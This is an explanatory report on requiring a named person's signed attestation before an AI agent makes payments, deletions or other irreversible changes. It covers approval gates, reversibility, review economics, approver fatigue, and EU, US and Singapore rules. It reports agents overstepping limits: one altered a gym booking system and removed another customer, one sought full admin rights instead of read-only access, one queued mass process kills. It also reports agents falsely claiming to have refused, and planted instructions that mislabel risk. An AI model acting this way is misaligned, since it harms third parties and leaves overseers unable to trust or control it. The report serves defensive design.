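# Requiring a Named Person's Attestation Before an AI Agent Takes a Costly or Irreversible Action

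## What is a named person's attestation for an AI agent's action?

A named person's attestation is a recorded statement in which an identified person authorises one particular action and vouches for stated facts about it. Organisations have long asked for such statements, for example on payment vouchers and prescriptions. The proposal is to require one before an AI agent does something costly or hard to undo. The agent can prepare a payment or a deletion, but it can't carry it out until a named person has agreed, on the record, to answer for it.

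An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to act on other systems. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD, 2026), joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five other national cyber agencies, lists an agent's usual parts as a language model, external tools and data sources, memory, and a planning routine. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, emphasizes that agents make decisions and act on them with limited human supervision. An agent with payment credentials that gets a supplier's bank details wrong can therefore send money to the wrong account, whereas a chatbot would only give a wrong answer.

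Even a small harm can be awkward. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), an AI assistant booking classes at an Australian gym altered the booking system to reserve places outside the permitted period, and took another customer off a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved that, and the assistant could not put the customer back.

### From proposal to execution

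A language model only produces text. To act, it writes a request in a fixed format that names an operation and gives its details, such as the amount and account for a payment. Ordinary software around the model reads the request and carries it out. Because these steps are separate, an organisation can put a gate between them, which is software that holds the request until it has checked the required attestation. The executor is the system beyond the gate that makes the change, such as a bank's payment system or a database.

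*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes, at 17:21:04, to release a $2.4 million wire transfer to one beneficiary. Company policy requires two approvers for wires over $100,000, so the transfer waits, and a second later the system issues approval requests that expire after fifteen minutes. Jordan Chen, a controller, signs at 17:24:40 with a key that only Chen holds. After both approvers have signed, the system marks the authorisation as used at 17:25:02, and nobody can use it for another transfer. Refusals are also signed, and the request ends permanently if an approver refuses or the fifteen minutes run out.

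The design is a proposal, and the company that develops the protocol has an interest in it and employs its author, Schrock. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, lists Schrock's text as an individual's draft that has not entered any of its publication streams.

All of this assumes that the agent has no other way to reach the executor. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) builds its scheme on that condition. The agent can plan freely but has no authority to execute the designated actions. It collects evidence and passes it to a hub, which either performs the action or issues a narrow permission for it. An agent that still has the database password can bypass the attestation requirement, either by mistake or because an attacker planted instructions in something it read.

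An organisation can also have the system that carries out the action require approval. *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, 2026) proposes an extension to OAuth, the common standard for giving software access to an account. The extension lets the system that holds the resource respond to an agent's request by requiring approval of that specific operation from a human user or someone with authority in the organisation.

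### Five things with overlapping names

Much of the confusion about human approval of agents comes from treating evidence of one thing as evidence of another. The table distinguishes five kinds of evidence, using one $48,000 supplier payment as the example.

| Term | What it settles | In the payment example |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Who is here | The finance manager enters a PIN and touches her security key |
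| Permission | What this account may do in general | Her account may release payments of up to $100,000 |
| Approval | Whether someone says yes to this action | She clicks "approve" on this payment |
| Attestation | Who authorises this action, and which facts that person vouches for | She signs: "Pay this invoice. I rang the supplier on the number in our files and confirmed the new account." |
| Remote attestation | What hardware or software a machine is running | Her security key proves to the server that it is a genuine device |

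A login is easiest to mistake for an approval when it involves a gesture. In *What proof of human presence must mean*, Gervais describes an agent about to send a confidential customer file to an outside adviser. The system matches a biometric sample to an employee's stored template and labels the transfer human-approved. But an attacker could have replayed the sample, and even an employee who was in front of the camera may not have known that a file was being sent. WebAuthn, a web standard for logging in, tests for presence by requiring a touch on the device, which shows only that somebody touched it. NIST asks for an explicit act, such as tapping a button, when a camera might capture a face during ordinary use. Gervais points out that this act shows an intention to log in, but the employee still hasn't agreed to send anything.

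Permission fails differently, because access controls authorise sessions and broad scopes and so miss fraud inside a valid session. Schrock gives the example of business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses by email as a supplier or an executive and gets an employee to change the account that receives a payment. The employee has logged in properly and has permission to edit supplier records, so the change passes every check. An agent that accepts a forged invoice as genuine would pass the same checks. Booth and colleagues list authentication, authorisation and the audit trail as separate problems, and ask how to tie an agent's actions back to a human's authorisation. NIST put that question to the public in February 2026 and had no answer of its own.

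Approval is the concept closest to attestation, and many systems require only approval. A click on "approve" records the manager's consent, but not whether she checked the bank account or assumed that someone in purchasing had. With an attestation, she has to state which. Gervais also warns about a looser use of "human-approved" for actions an agent took under a standing mandate, which is permission given in advance for a whole class of actions. Specific approval and a standing mandate can both be legitimate, but the record should show which one the agent acted under.

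In the technical sense, attestation is evidence about a system's condition, not a person's consent. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the IETF's reference document on the subject, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes an "Attester", typically a device, that produces evidence about its own condition so that another system can decide whether to trust it. A bank's servers might reject a machine that is not in a known good state. A single signature can involve both senses of the word. When a manager signs with a security key, the server relies on the key to have checked her fingerprint or PIN, so it needs proof that the key is genuine. Remote attestation provides that proof, but no information about what she decided.

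Salfeld-Nebgen uses "attestation" in yet another sense, to mean a signed statement from an independent service that something is true. A product advertised as having "attested" agent actions may therefore offer any of these kinds of attestation, so the buyer has to ask who attested, and to what.

### A decision and some claims of fact

The sentence that the finance manager signs has two different parts. One part, "Pay this invoice", is a decision, and it authorises the payment if the payment is within her authority. Even if she decided badly, the company has consented, and anyone who doubts it can look up her approval limit.

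"I confirmed the new account" is a claim of fact, and her seniority does not affect whether the account belongs to the supplier. If the fraudster had earlier got the supplier's phone number changed in the files as well, she could make the call honestly and still reach the wrong person. The company would then send a properly authorised payment to the fraudster.

In a worked example from UT Austin lecture slides, an agent proposes to publish a make-up quiz for one student. The proposal specifies the course, the student, the opening and closing times, and a fingerprint of the questions, all of which are for the teacher to decide. The same proposal also lists two preconditions: the student has made no attempts, and the quiz is not yet published. These describe the state of the course system, and whether they are true does not depend on what the teacher wants.

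A statement like "Deleting this table is safe" combines a claim, that the table holds only test data, with a decision, that we can live without it. If the deletion goes wrong, it will be hard to tell whether the person who signed was mistaken about the data or had accepted the risk. To make the attestation usable, the gate should require the claim and the decision separately.

The existing proposals tend to supply one part each. In Schrock's scheme, a person makes the decision, and the signature covers the exact action, the policy and the time window. Any explanation comes from the agent's side, such as an optional note on why it asked for a human, and under the draft, implementers should treat it as an unverified claim. In Salfeld-Nebgen's scheme, a fixed rule decides without a person, based on statements signed by separate services. For a software release, these statements confirm that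 the tests passed, at least two reviewers approved and no serious vulnerabilities remain. The services are better placed than a busy manager to establish these facts, but the limit is similar, since the hub can verify that a service signed a statement but not that the statement is true.

### Where the idea comes from

The oldest version is requiring a second person to approve a payment. One clerk prepares a voucher, a supervisor approves it, and a different clerk issues the cheque. Under this rule, called separation of duties, whoever proposes an action may not also approve it. The rule applies to each voucher separately, so the same clerk may prepare one voucher and issue the cheque for another.

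Salfeld-Nebgen draws two more precedents from law and medicine. A notarised document names the date, the parties and the transaction, so nobody can later use it to support a different deal. The notary ordinarily vouches for who signed and leaves the truth of the contents to the parties. A prescription for a controlled drug requires a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid registration for the prescriber, each from a separate source. In both cases, the institution requires evidence at the time of the act, and nobody supervises the professional's reasoning. This approach carries over fairly well to AI agents because it doesn't require access to the model's internal workings.

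In computer security, the idea dates back to 1987, when David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney compared military and commercial policies for protecting data. Military policy was mostly about secrecy, but they argued that businesses usually care more about having correct records. University of Cambridge's *Commercial Security* summarizes their work and highlights two safeguards. The first is separation of function, so that no single person carries out a sensitive sequence of steps alone. The second is comparison with the world, such as counting the stock in a warehouse to see whether it matches the inventory file. Clark and Wilson added that staff should change important data only through programs that someone has certified to keep the records consistent.

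Security specialists met for three days that October in response to the paper, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. The paper's two safeguards correspond to the two parts of an attestation. Dividing the work governs who gets to decide, and the stock count tests the claims. Clark and Wilson wanted both, so the stock still had to be counted even if a second person had signed the ledger.

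### What the requirement is for

A clerk who prepares a voucher can explain herself, and can lose her job or face prosecution. An AI agent doing the same work cannot be held to account in these ways, so the person who releases the action bears more of the responsibility. Supporters of a named attestation expect it to stop errors, establish who is responsible and leave evidence. These purposes correspond roughly to three gaps that Schrock finds in existing controls.

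The most obvious benefit of attestation is stopping errors, though this depends entirely on the person noticing them. Someone who knows the business looks at the exact action while it can still be prevented, and can see, for example, that the beneficiary is new or that the database is the live one.

Holding someone responsible requires a name and a record that stays reliable when people dispute who said what. Schrock writes that human approval, where it exists today, is typically a click in a workflow tool, stored in a database that the tool's operator can alter. If a manager disputes the click, both she and the employer who wants to hold her to it have little evidence to support their claims.

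Auditors, regulators and trading partners often have to rely on logs from the organisation whose conduct they are examining. A signature gives them evidence they can check themselves, so they depend less on those logs.

An organisation can achieve one of these purposes without the others, so success at one is poor evidence of success at another. A manager who signs sixty requests an afternoon without reading them takes responsibility and leaves a record, but doesn't stop any errors. If a colleague glances over and points out that the account is wrong, that stops an error without leaving a record. Schrock defines a grade of deployment in which actions run regardless and the receipts serve only for audit.

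Schrock now claims less about what a receipt proves. In July 2026, the opening of Schrock's draft said it would bind "a named, accountable human approver" to one exact action. By the revision of 9 August, Schrock had replaced those words with "an enrolled approver key" and added that "A receipt is evidence, not authorization." Schrock also added that checking a receipt offline does not establish that the approver understood the action, that it was legal or safe, or that it took place. The next revision, later that month, kept the narrower wording. Whoever runs the organisation's directory of keys is responsible for linking each key to a person. Chen's signature on the $2.4 million wire counts as Chen's only if someone made sure that Jordan Chen held the key when it was added to the directory.

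## Which actions should need an attestation first?

The strongest candidates are actions where a mistake would cause a large, irrecoverable loss and a person has a real chance of noticing the mistake in time. Most of what an agent does, such as reading files, running searches and editing drafts, doesn't meet these criteria, and a manager who had to sign for every step would have little time for other work. An organisation therefore needs a rule for picking out the few actions that need an attestation.

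The published lists of tests overlap considerably, but no single test identifies every action that should need an attestation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends weighing whether an action is reversible, how far its effects reach, how confident the agent is, what the action costs, and whether the agent has done it before. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) proposes checkpoints before consequential changes that are hard to reverse, at moments of high uncertainty, and where an action affects people other than the user who delegated it. Another test is whether the agent has the authority to act.

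| Test | Trigger in Schrock's draft | A case it catches | A case it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can undo it | irreversibility | Deleting the only copy of the customer records | A wire that the bank could recall for an hour, if nobody looks within the hour |
| The loss is large | magnitude | A $2.4 million wire | The same sum sent as 25 smaller wires |
| It harms third parties | none | Taking another customer off a waiting list | Deleting the company's own accounts |
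| It is new | novelty | The first payment to a new bank account | A regular monthly payment for the wrong amount |
| The agent is unsure | uncertainty | An invoice that could belong to either of two suppliers | A forged invoice that the agent takes for genuine |
| The agent lacks authority | authority gap | Granting itself administrator rights | A payment within its limit to a fraudster |

The triggers come from the July 2026 version of Schrock's draft, where an agent that gives a reason for passing an action to a human must choose exactly one of six. The sixth, "policy rule", covers cases where a fixed rule required a signature and none of the other five explains why. Choosing only one loses information. In Schrock's example, the agent picks "magnitude" for the large wire transfer and mentions only in a free-text note that the payee is new, so anyone counting triggers later would not see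 this.

No trigger covers harm to third parties. Shi and DiFranzo give the example of a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel. The company running the agent may lose nothing, so the action looks inexpensive to it, and the passenger had no say in delegating the job. A test based on the size of the loss works only if it includes other people's losses.

The agent's own uncertainty is a useful but weak signal for when to require an attestation. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that its coding agent, Claude Code, asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that the agent may still stop at the wrong moments. An unsure agent should usually ask a question, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends, because a manager can't sensibly vouch for a payment when the agent doesn't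 know whom it is paying.

Another test is whether the agent has the authority to act, regardless of how likely a mistake is. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. An automated check blocked the attempt. Even if the change had been harmless, nobody had agreed to it, and only someone entitled to grant that role could approve it.

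### What it takes to undo an action

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says that irreversible actions always warrant approval, and lists deleting files, sending emails and making purchases. But the same operation may be easy to undo in one setting and impossible to undo in another. *Revisable by Design* (2026) calls an action irreversible if nothing can compensate for it or if compensation would cost too much, so whether an action counts as irreversible depends partly on who would bear that cost.

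*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have a full record of that state, the actor must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen the changed state or acted on it.

A deletion with a tested backup can meet all three, but not indefinitely. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file, a second writer then changed a different paragraph, and restoring the saved copy erased the second writer's work in all four test files. Merging the two sets of changes kept that work. Similarly, dropping a database table that the agent had created destroyed a row that someone had added since, even though the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted. A backup is therefore safest before other people build on the mistake.

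Whether closing a browser tab is reversible can depend on the browser and the type of editor. When the researchers closed a tab with an unsaved draft in a plain text box, reopening the tab restored the text in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. A draft in a rich-text editor was lost in all three. A rule that classifies "close tab" as reversible would be wrong for some of these drafts.

An email that a customer has read fails the third condition, and deleting it afterwards doesn't change that. Waghmare and Sufi classify any intended delivery to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can still delete the stored copy. An unread message to a colleague is less clear-cut, since the sender may be able to withdraw it.

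A payment inside its recall window falls between reversible and irreversible. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) has a category for actions that an agent can reverse only while a stated condition holds, and its system checks that condition against current records. Another category covers actions that someone can compensate for at a loss, such as a cancellation fee. If a bank will recall a transfer for only one hour, a company that reconciles its accounts on Fridays will probably notice a mistake too late. The need for an attestation should therefore depend on the loss that would remain after any recovery someone would realistically attempt.

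### How many actions are irreversible?

Probably few actions should need an attestation first. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls (single requests from a model to a tool) made by customers through its public API, and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent making 1,000 calls a day would take about eight irreversible actions daily.

The figure is only a rough guide. It covers one provider from late 2025 to early 2026. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic's staff could not inspect the underlying data because of privacy limits. Claude saw each call in isolation, so it could not judge the combined effect of a series of calls and may not have known whether a backup existed. Long tasks with many repeated steps count for more in the sample, and software engineering made up nearly half of it, so a company whose agents mostly handle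 refunds would likely see a different share. Some calls were tests with no real effects.

Irreversible actions make up a much larger share of tools than of calls. In the draft registry that Waghmare and Sufi built, 115 of 536 tools (21.5%) are labeled irreversible. Both figures can be right because an agent may have a tool that deletes databases and almost never use it. A gate that holds calls will therefore interrupt people much less often than the tool count would imply. But eight requests a day is still too many if most are routine customer emails, so irreversibility can only produce a shortlist.

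### What a review is worth

A simple sum helps to trim that list. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, d the chance that the attester stops it if it is wrong, and L the loss that nobody can recover. Without an attestation the expected loss is p × L. The attester removes a share d of it, so as a check on error an attestation pays when

p × d × L > cost of review + cost of delay + cost of wrongful refusals

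The sum should include wrongful refusals, because an attester will sometimes stop an action that was right. If the attester blocks a payment that was due, for example, the supplier may stop delivering.

At least one study has measured d. In a coding study by Anthropic, paid testers stopped 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. That rate fell to about 5% after fifty or more earlier prompts. The values of p and L below are invented.

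| Action | p | L | Worth of a review at d = 13.6% | Worth at d = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large payment | 1% | $500,000 | $680 | $250 |
| Small refund | 0.1% | $200 | 2.7 cents | 1 cent |

A few minutes of a manager's time cost far less than $250 and far more than 3 cents, so an attestation is clearly worth requiring for the large payment but not for the refund. An attester who calls the supplier before signing should have a much higher d than someone clicking through coding prompts, which would justify a longer and more expensive review.

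Most of the six tests affect this calculation. Novelty and uncertainty are reasons to think p is high. Irreversibility and size determine L, and the third-party test determines whose losses L includes. Because the terms are multiplied, no single test is enough. If the $500,000 is going to a long-standing supplier at an unchanged account, and the chance of error is one in 100,000, the review is worth 68 cents. An organisation can also reduce L by making the action reversible, and may then not need the attestation.

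The sum treats d as fixed, but d depends on how many other actions the organisation sends to the same person. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a model that leaves this out. The model weighs the cost of reviewing an action against the harm from an unreviewed one, and allows errors to spread through later unreviewed actions. It counts no harm from reviewed actions, which amounts to assuming that d is 100%. Under that assumption, the paper's illustration has about a fifth of an agent's actions reviewed when the expected harm per action is a third of the review cost, and almost all of them when it is 80%.

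Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches everything for the first 25 requests, then tires and becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a floor of 20%. On 125 deliberately difficult coding actions, sending 64% of them to the reviewer let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while sending all of them let 57% through. Turan notes that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and needs confirming in a study of real people. The percentages therefore mean little, but the direction is plausible. Companies that sell agents have raised the same worry. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft argued in a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers, while Perplexity and Anthropic named approval fatigue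 as a core weakness.

Suppose, still using the invented figures, that a company adds fifty $200 refunds to the queue ahead of the large payment, and that this lowers d from 13.6% to 5%. Reviewing the refunds is worth at most $1.36 in total, but adding them reduces the value of reviewing the payment by $430.

The calculation above leaves out actions that merit an attestation for responsibility alone. If an agent is about to close a customer's account or dismiss a contractor, the people affected have good reason to want to know who decided. An attestation is useful here even if d is close to zero, meaning the attester would almost never change the outcome. The company should record responsibility as the reason when it adds such an action to the list. Where a law or official rule requires approval, the company has to obtain it regardless of the calculation.

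### Small actions that add up

A limit on each action is easy to get around. If only wires over $100,000 need approval, an agent can send $2.4 million without approval as 25 wires of $96,000. An attacker might arrange this, but an agent might also do it without meaning to evade the limit, because it divided a job into convenient pieces.

A company can address this by counting totals as well as single actions. Schrock recommends handling volume with thresholds, lists of permitted recipients and velocity rules, which limit how much can happen in a given period. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) suggests that the software coordinating an agent's work should call for manual review when costs accumulate or behaviour looks unusual. The company has to decide what to total. A daily limit for each agent won't help if five agents can pay the same account, so the company also needs a running total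 for each recipient.

Applying the cost test to totals can also change its result. Suppose an agent is about to issue 1,000 refunds of $200, with a 0.1% chance that it has misread the refund policy and will get every one of them wrong. At d = 13.6%, a separate review of each refund is still worth under 3 cents, while a single attestation for the whole batch is worth $27.20. The batch attestation gives the same total expected saving with one review instead of a thousand, and it shows the attester the full $200,000 at stake.

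Scale can also turn routine maintenance, such as ending a process, into a serious operation. Anthropic reports that during a long internal session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (small units of running software) and had queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of processors in the middle of training jobs. An automated check flagged the commands before they ran.

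Scoring systems can miss costs that add up over many small actions. Kang and colleagues give a sequence of actions the score of its least reversible step, so one irreversible step brings the whole sequence down to zero. That is sensible when a single step is dangerous, but it gives a thousand cancellations, each with a small fee, the same score as one, although the total fee is a thousand times larger.

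Steps that are harmless on their own can be dangerous in combination. For example, an agent that reads a confidential file and then sends a message can leak the file. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that treats any outgoing transfer as irreversible once the agent has read data, unless the recipient is on an approved list. They replayed recorded agent runs, including 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. The rule would have held that action in all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether a step reads or writes. This improvement depends entirely on counting web requests as a way for data to get out. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the rule added only nine approval requests, but each rule would have produced about 1,900 in total, or roughly three for every two runs.

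### Who classifies the action?

The agent shouldn't decide alone which actions need an attestation, because whatever led it to propose a wrong action can also lead it to misclassify that action. An agent that takes a forged invoice for genuine will rate the payment as routine. An attacker who hides instructions in the invoice can also tell the agent to describe the payment as low-risk. The agent's account of its own conduct isn't dependable either. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents recognise when not to act, found cases where agents carried out an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused.

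Under Schrock's draft, software applying the policy must not use the agent's stated trigger to lower a threshold or skip an approver. The agent can use it only to ask for more scrutiny. Zagarella (2026), in *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions*, points out that anyone who can influence the risk rating can weaken the requirement without causing a refusal. The action goes through as low-risk, so there is no blocked request to investigate. Zagarella therefore recommends watching for ratings that drift below those of similar past actions.

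Labels from the tool's supplier are a possible substitute. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a supplier label a tool as read-only or destructive, but warns against relying on these labels unless the source is trustworthy. Waghmare and Sufi compared suppliers' labels with their own draft labels for 481 tools and found that 118 differed. For 20 tools, the supplier's labels would have let an action proceed where the draft labels required approval. For another 41, the supplier's labels would have required approval where the draft labels let the action proceed.

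A label on a tool is too coarse. Anthropic notes that the same command can be a routine upload or a code leak, depending on whether the destination is private or public. Its automated check looks up the destination before the command runs, and checks for unsaved work before running a command that might discard it. A payment gate should likewise read the amount and account from the request, and check independently whether the account is new.

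People can write the rules in advance, as they did for each tool in Kang and colleagues' system. Others can then inspect the assumptions behind the rules, though those assumptions may still be wrong. Strict rules can also reduce task performance. When the system refused every action that scored too low, average task scores rose in only eight of eighteen combinations of model and task area. Those scores measure completed work, not prevented harm, so the experiment can't show whether the refusals prevented enough harm to justify the losses.

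People also disagree about what is risky. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft labels, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions in batches, 75 matched and most of the rest came out stricter. Some of the differences depended on whether to assume that an outsider had seen the change, or on who could reverse it. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic one called 87 of 125 actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. These reviewers were simulated, but real managers also differ in how much risk they will accept, and more data about the action won't resolve that.

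The choice therefore belongs to whoever is responsible for the system the action would change, such as the finance director for payments or the database owner for deletions. That person should write the rule down before the agent starts work, and the gate should apply it to the details of each request and hold anything the rule doesn't cover. Zagarella proposes tightening the requirement after a single failed check and relaxing it only after a sustained run of good results. Few organisations publish their own rules. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agents and found the placement of checkpoints clearly visible in only six, although undisclosed rules may well exist.

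## What do laws and official guidance already require?

Many governments ask for human oversight of AI, but none of the main laws or guidance documents requires a named person to attest to an exact action before an AI agent takes it. Two binding rules come close, each in a narrow field. In the EU, two people will have to confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it, and the system's logs will have to identify both people. In California, a licensed clinician must make the decision before a health insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary, and the insurer must tell the requesting doctor which clinician was responsible.

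### Oversight of high-risk systems in the EU

The EU AI Act applies to the companies that supply AI systems (providers) and the organisations that use them (deployers). Its human-oversight duties cover only "high-risk" systems, which include software for screening job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness and recognising faces at a distance. An agent that pays a firm's suppliers or cleans up its databases would usually not count as high-risk.

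Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against trusting it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each action beforehand. A recruitment agent could reject applicants all day while a supervisor watched, and the design might still comply if the supervisor could step in and reverse the rejections. Being able to step in helps much less when the first wrong action is irreversible.

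Deployers have a matching duty to choose the overseers. The European Commission's *Article 26*, which gives the act's wording before an amendment in July 2026, requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer assigns these people to a system, but the article doesn't require them to decide on each output, and the deployer can organise the work as it likes.

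A much stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that two people should verify the result before the deployer acts on it. Article 14(5) requires both to be competent and to verify it separately. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, also in its wording before the amendment, the system must be able to log who took part in the verification, which database it searched and which input led to the match. An investigator could then identify the two people who verified a particular match.

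Those two people confirm whose face it is, which is only the factual half of an attestation. Somebody else may decide to make an arrest, and Article 12 doesn't require the log to identify that person. The two verifiers also don't have to sign a statement of what they compared. The deployer must keep the logs for at least six months, which may be too short for a dispute over a wrongful arrest. The two-person rule also has a large exemption for police, border, migration and asylum uses where the rule is disproportionate under EU or national law.

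When police use an AI system to search recordings for a suspect after the event, Article 26 requires them to ask a court, or an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review, to authorise that use. They may make the request up to 48 hours after using the system. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the personal data linked to that use, but this wouldn't undo an arrest they had already made. Police don't need authorisation for an initial identification based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the offence.

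None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Leaseurope, a European leasing industry federation, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. Slovenia's regulator AKOS confirms the December 2027 date for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification.

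### The right to a human decision under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This rule covers an agent that refuses someone a loan, and may cover one that closes a customer's account. It doesn't cover an agent that wipes a company's sales forecasts, however much the company loses.

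The right has three exceptions. An organisation may leave the decision to a machine if a contract with the person makes that necessary, if EU or national law allows it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. So a human reviewer might not get involved until after the agent has acted.

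An organisation can also avoid the restriction by having a person make the decision, but a token click isn't enough. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in deactivating drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score could itself count as an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it. Having a manager approve whatever the score implies may therefore make no legal difference.

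Article 22 is stricter than most approval rules for agents in one respect, because it depends on whether a person really decided. But it doesn't require the organisation to identify that person, either to the customer or in its own records.

### Decisions that US rules reserve for people

California's SB 1120 has applied to health plans and health insurers since January 2025. When a doctor asks an insurer to cover a treatment, software may help process the request, but it may not refuse, delay or change the treatment on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, must make that decision. The reviewer must consider the doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

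One of the sections SB 1120 amended in the state's Health and Safety Code already had a naming requirement. When a health plan refuses a request, its written reply to the doctor must give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. A qualified person therefore decides before the refusal takes effect, and the doctor can call that person to dispute it.

Of the binding rules, this one comes closest to requiring a named person to decide on one exact action, but it doesn't require that person to vouch for facts. Although the plan must explain its clinical reasons, the reviewer doesn't have to sign a statement such as "I read this patient's history". If a patient later claims that nobody opened the file, the name in the letter identifies whom to ask but is little evidence that the reviewer opened it.

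Using nuclear weapons is the most extreme case of an irreversible action. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use them. The annual US defence act, which became law the following month, made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use requires positive human action. The leaders' statement is a political commitment, and the act doesn't prescribe how to prove compliance with its policy. In the United States, the decision already belongs to the president, so neither text had to specify who makes it.

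### Guidance written for agents

Official guidance on AI agents deals much more directly with payments and deletions, but it is advisory. ASD and its partners, including the US agencies CISA and NSA, advise organisations to require human approval before an agent takes a high-impact action, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. They also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, which protects evidence an investigator would need. They say the system's designers or operators, rather than the agent, should decide when an action needs approval.

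The guidance recommends cryptographic signatures on authorised commands and, separately, that organisations assign responsibility for errors. These are most of the elements of an attestation, but the guidance doesn't connect them. A machine could supply the signature, and the person who approved the action need not be the one responsible for it.

In one of ASD's scenarios, an attacker takes over a procurement agent with broad privileges, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because every action is recorded under a trusted agent's identity. If each large payment also required a named person's signature, the attacker would have to forge one or deceive a signatory, and an unsigned payment would stand out.

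ASD more broadly advises using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An organisation that followed this advice closely would seldom need the rule requiring approval for high-impact actions. But many organisations already give agents riskier or more sensitive tasks, so the approval rule may matter more in practice than the broader advice.

NIST's draft on agent identity and authorisation, by Booth and colleagues, only asks the public questions, so it imposes no duty on anyone.

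The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, IMDA, is voluntary. Version 1.5 appeared on 20 May and was updated on 5 June. It recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data or making a payment, and when an agent does something unusual, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Organisations can also let users add their own limits, for example on purchases above a certain amount.

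IMDA advises keeping approval requests short and making the risk clear, because people struggle to judge long logs. For high-risk actions, an organisation can require the approver to write a justification before approving or rejecting. This is the closest the framework comes to an attestation, because the approver has to commit to reasons, but it is optional and IMDA doesn't ask for the approver's name. If the approvers are unreachable, the system should refuse the action by default.

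The framework also recommends checking whether approvers are still paying attention. An organisation can track how long they take to respond and how often they reject or change the agent's proposals, which is called the override rate. A low override rate may mean that people are approving everything, and very quick responses may indicate fatigue or too much trust in the agent. Neither number is much use unless the organisation knows how often the agent is wrong. For example, a 1% override rate would be about right if 1% of the agent's proposals were bad, but alarming if 10% were.

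The human approval that IMDA accepts can be quite broad. One of its case studies is CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent. CodeBuddy asks before it edits files, but the engineer's approval is a standing mandate that lasts for the whole session. Approval for shell commands, which are text instructions to the computer's operating system, can also be a standing mandate, permanent for a given project or command.

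CodeBuddy can ask for approval again if a later command looks suspicious. For example, an engineer may have permanently approved a command that downloads documentation, and the agent may later propose the same command with an extra instruction that writes a file. Asking again is a sensible safeguard, but it relies on software to notice the difference. If a rule tied each approval to one exact action, the changed command would need a new approval whether or not it looked suspicious.

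For accountability, IMDA's framework recommends giving every agent a unique identity and tying it to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. A company could therefore follow the framework without naming a person, for example by recording "Accounts Payable" as the party responsible for its payment agent.

### Singapore's banks and insurers

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, has published two relevant documents that differ greatly in regulatory weight. MAS published the first, its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management, on 7 October 2026. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, and set out what MAS expects as a supervisor. Failing to follow a MAS guideline isn't an offence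 in itself, but it can affect how MAS rates an institution's risk.

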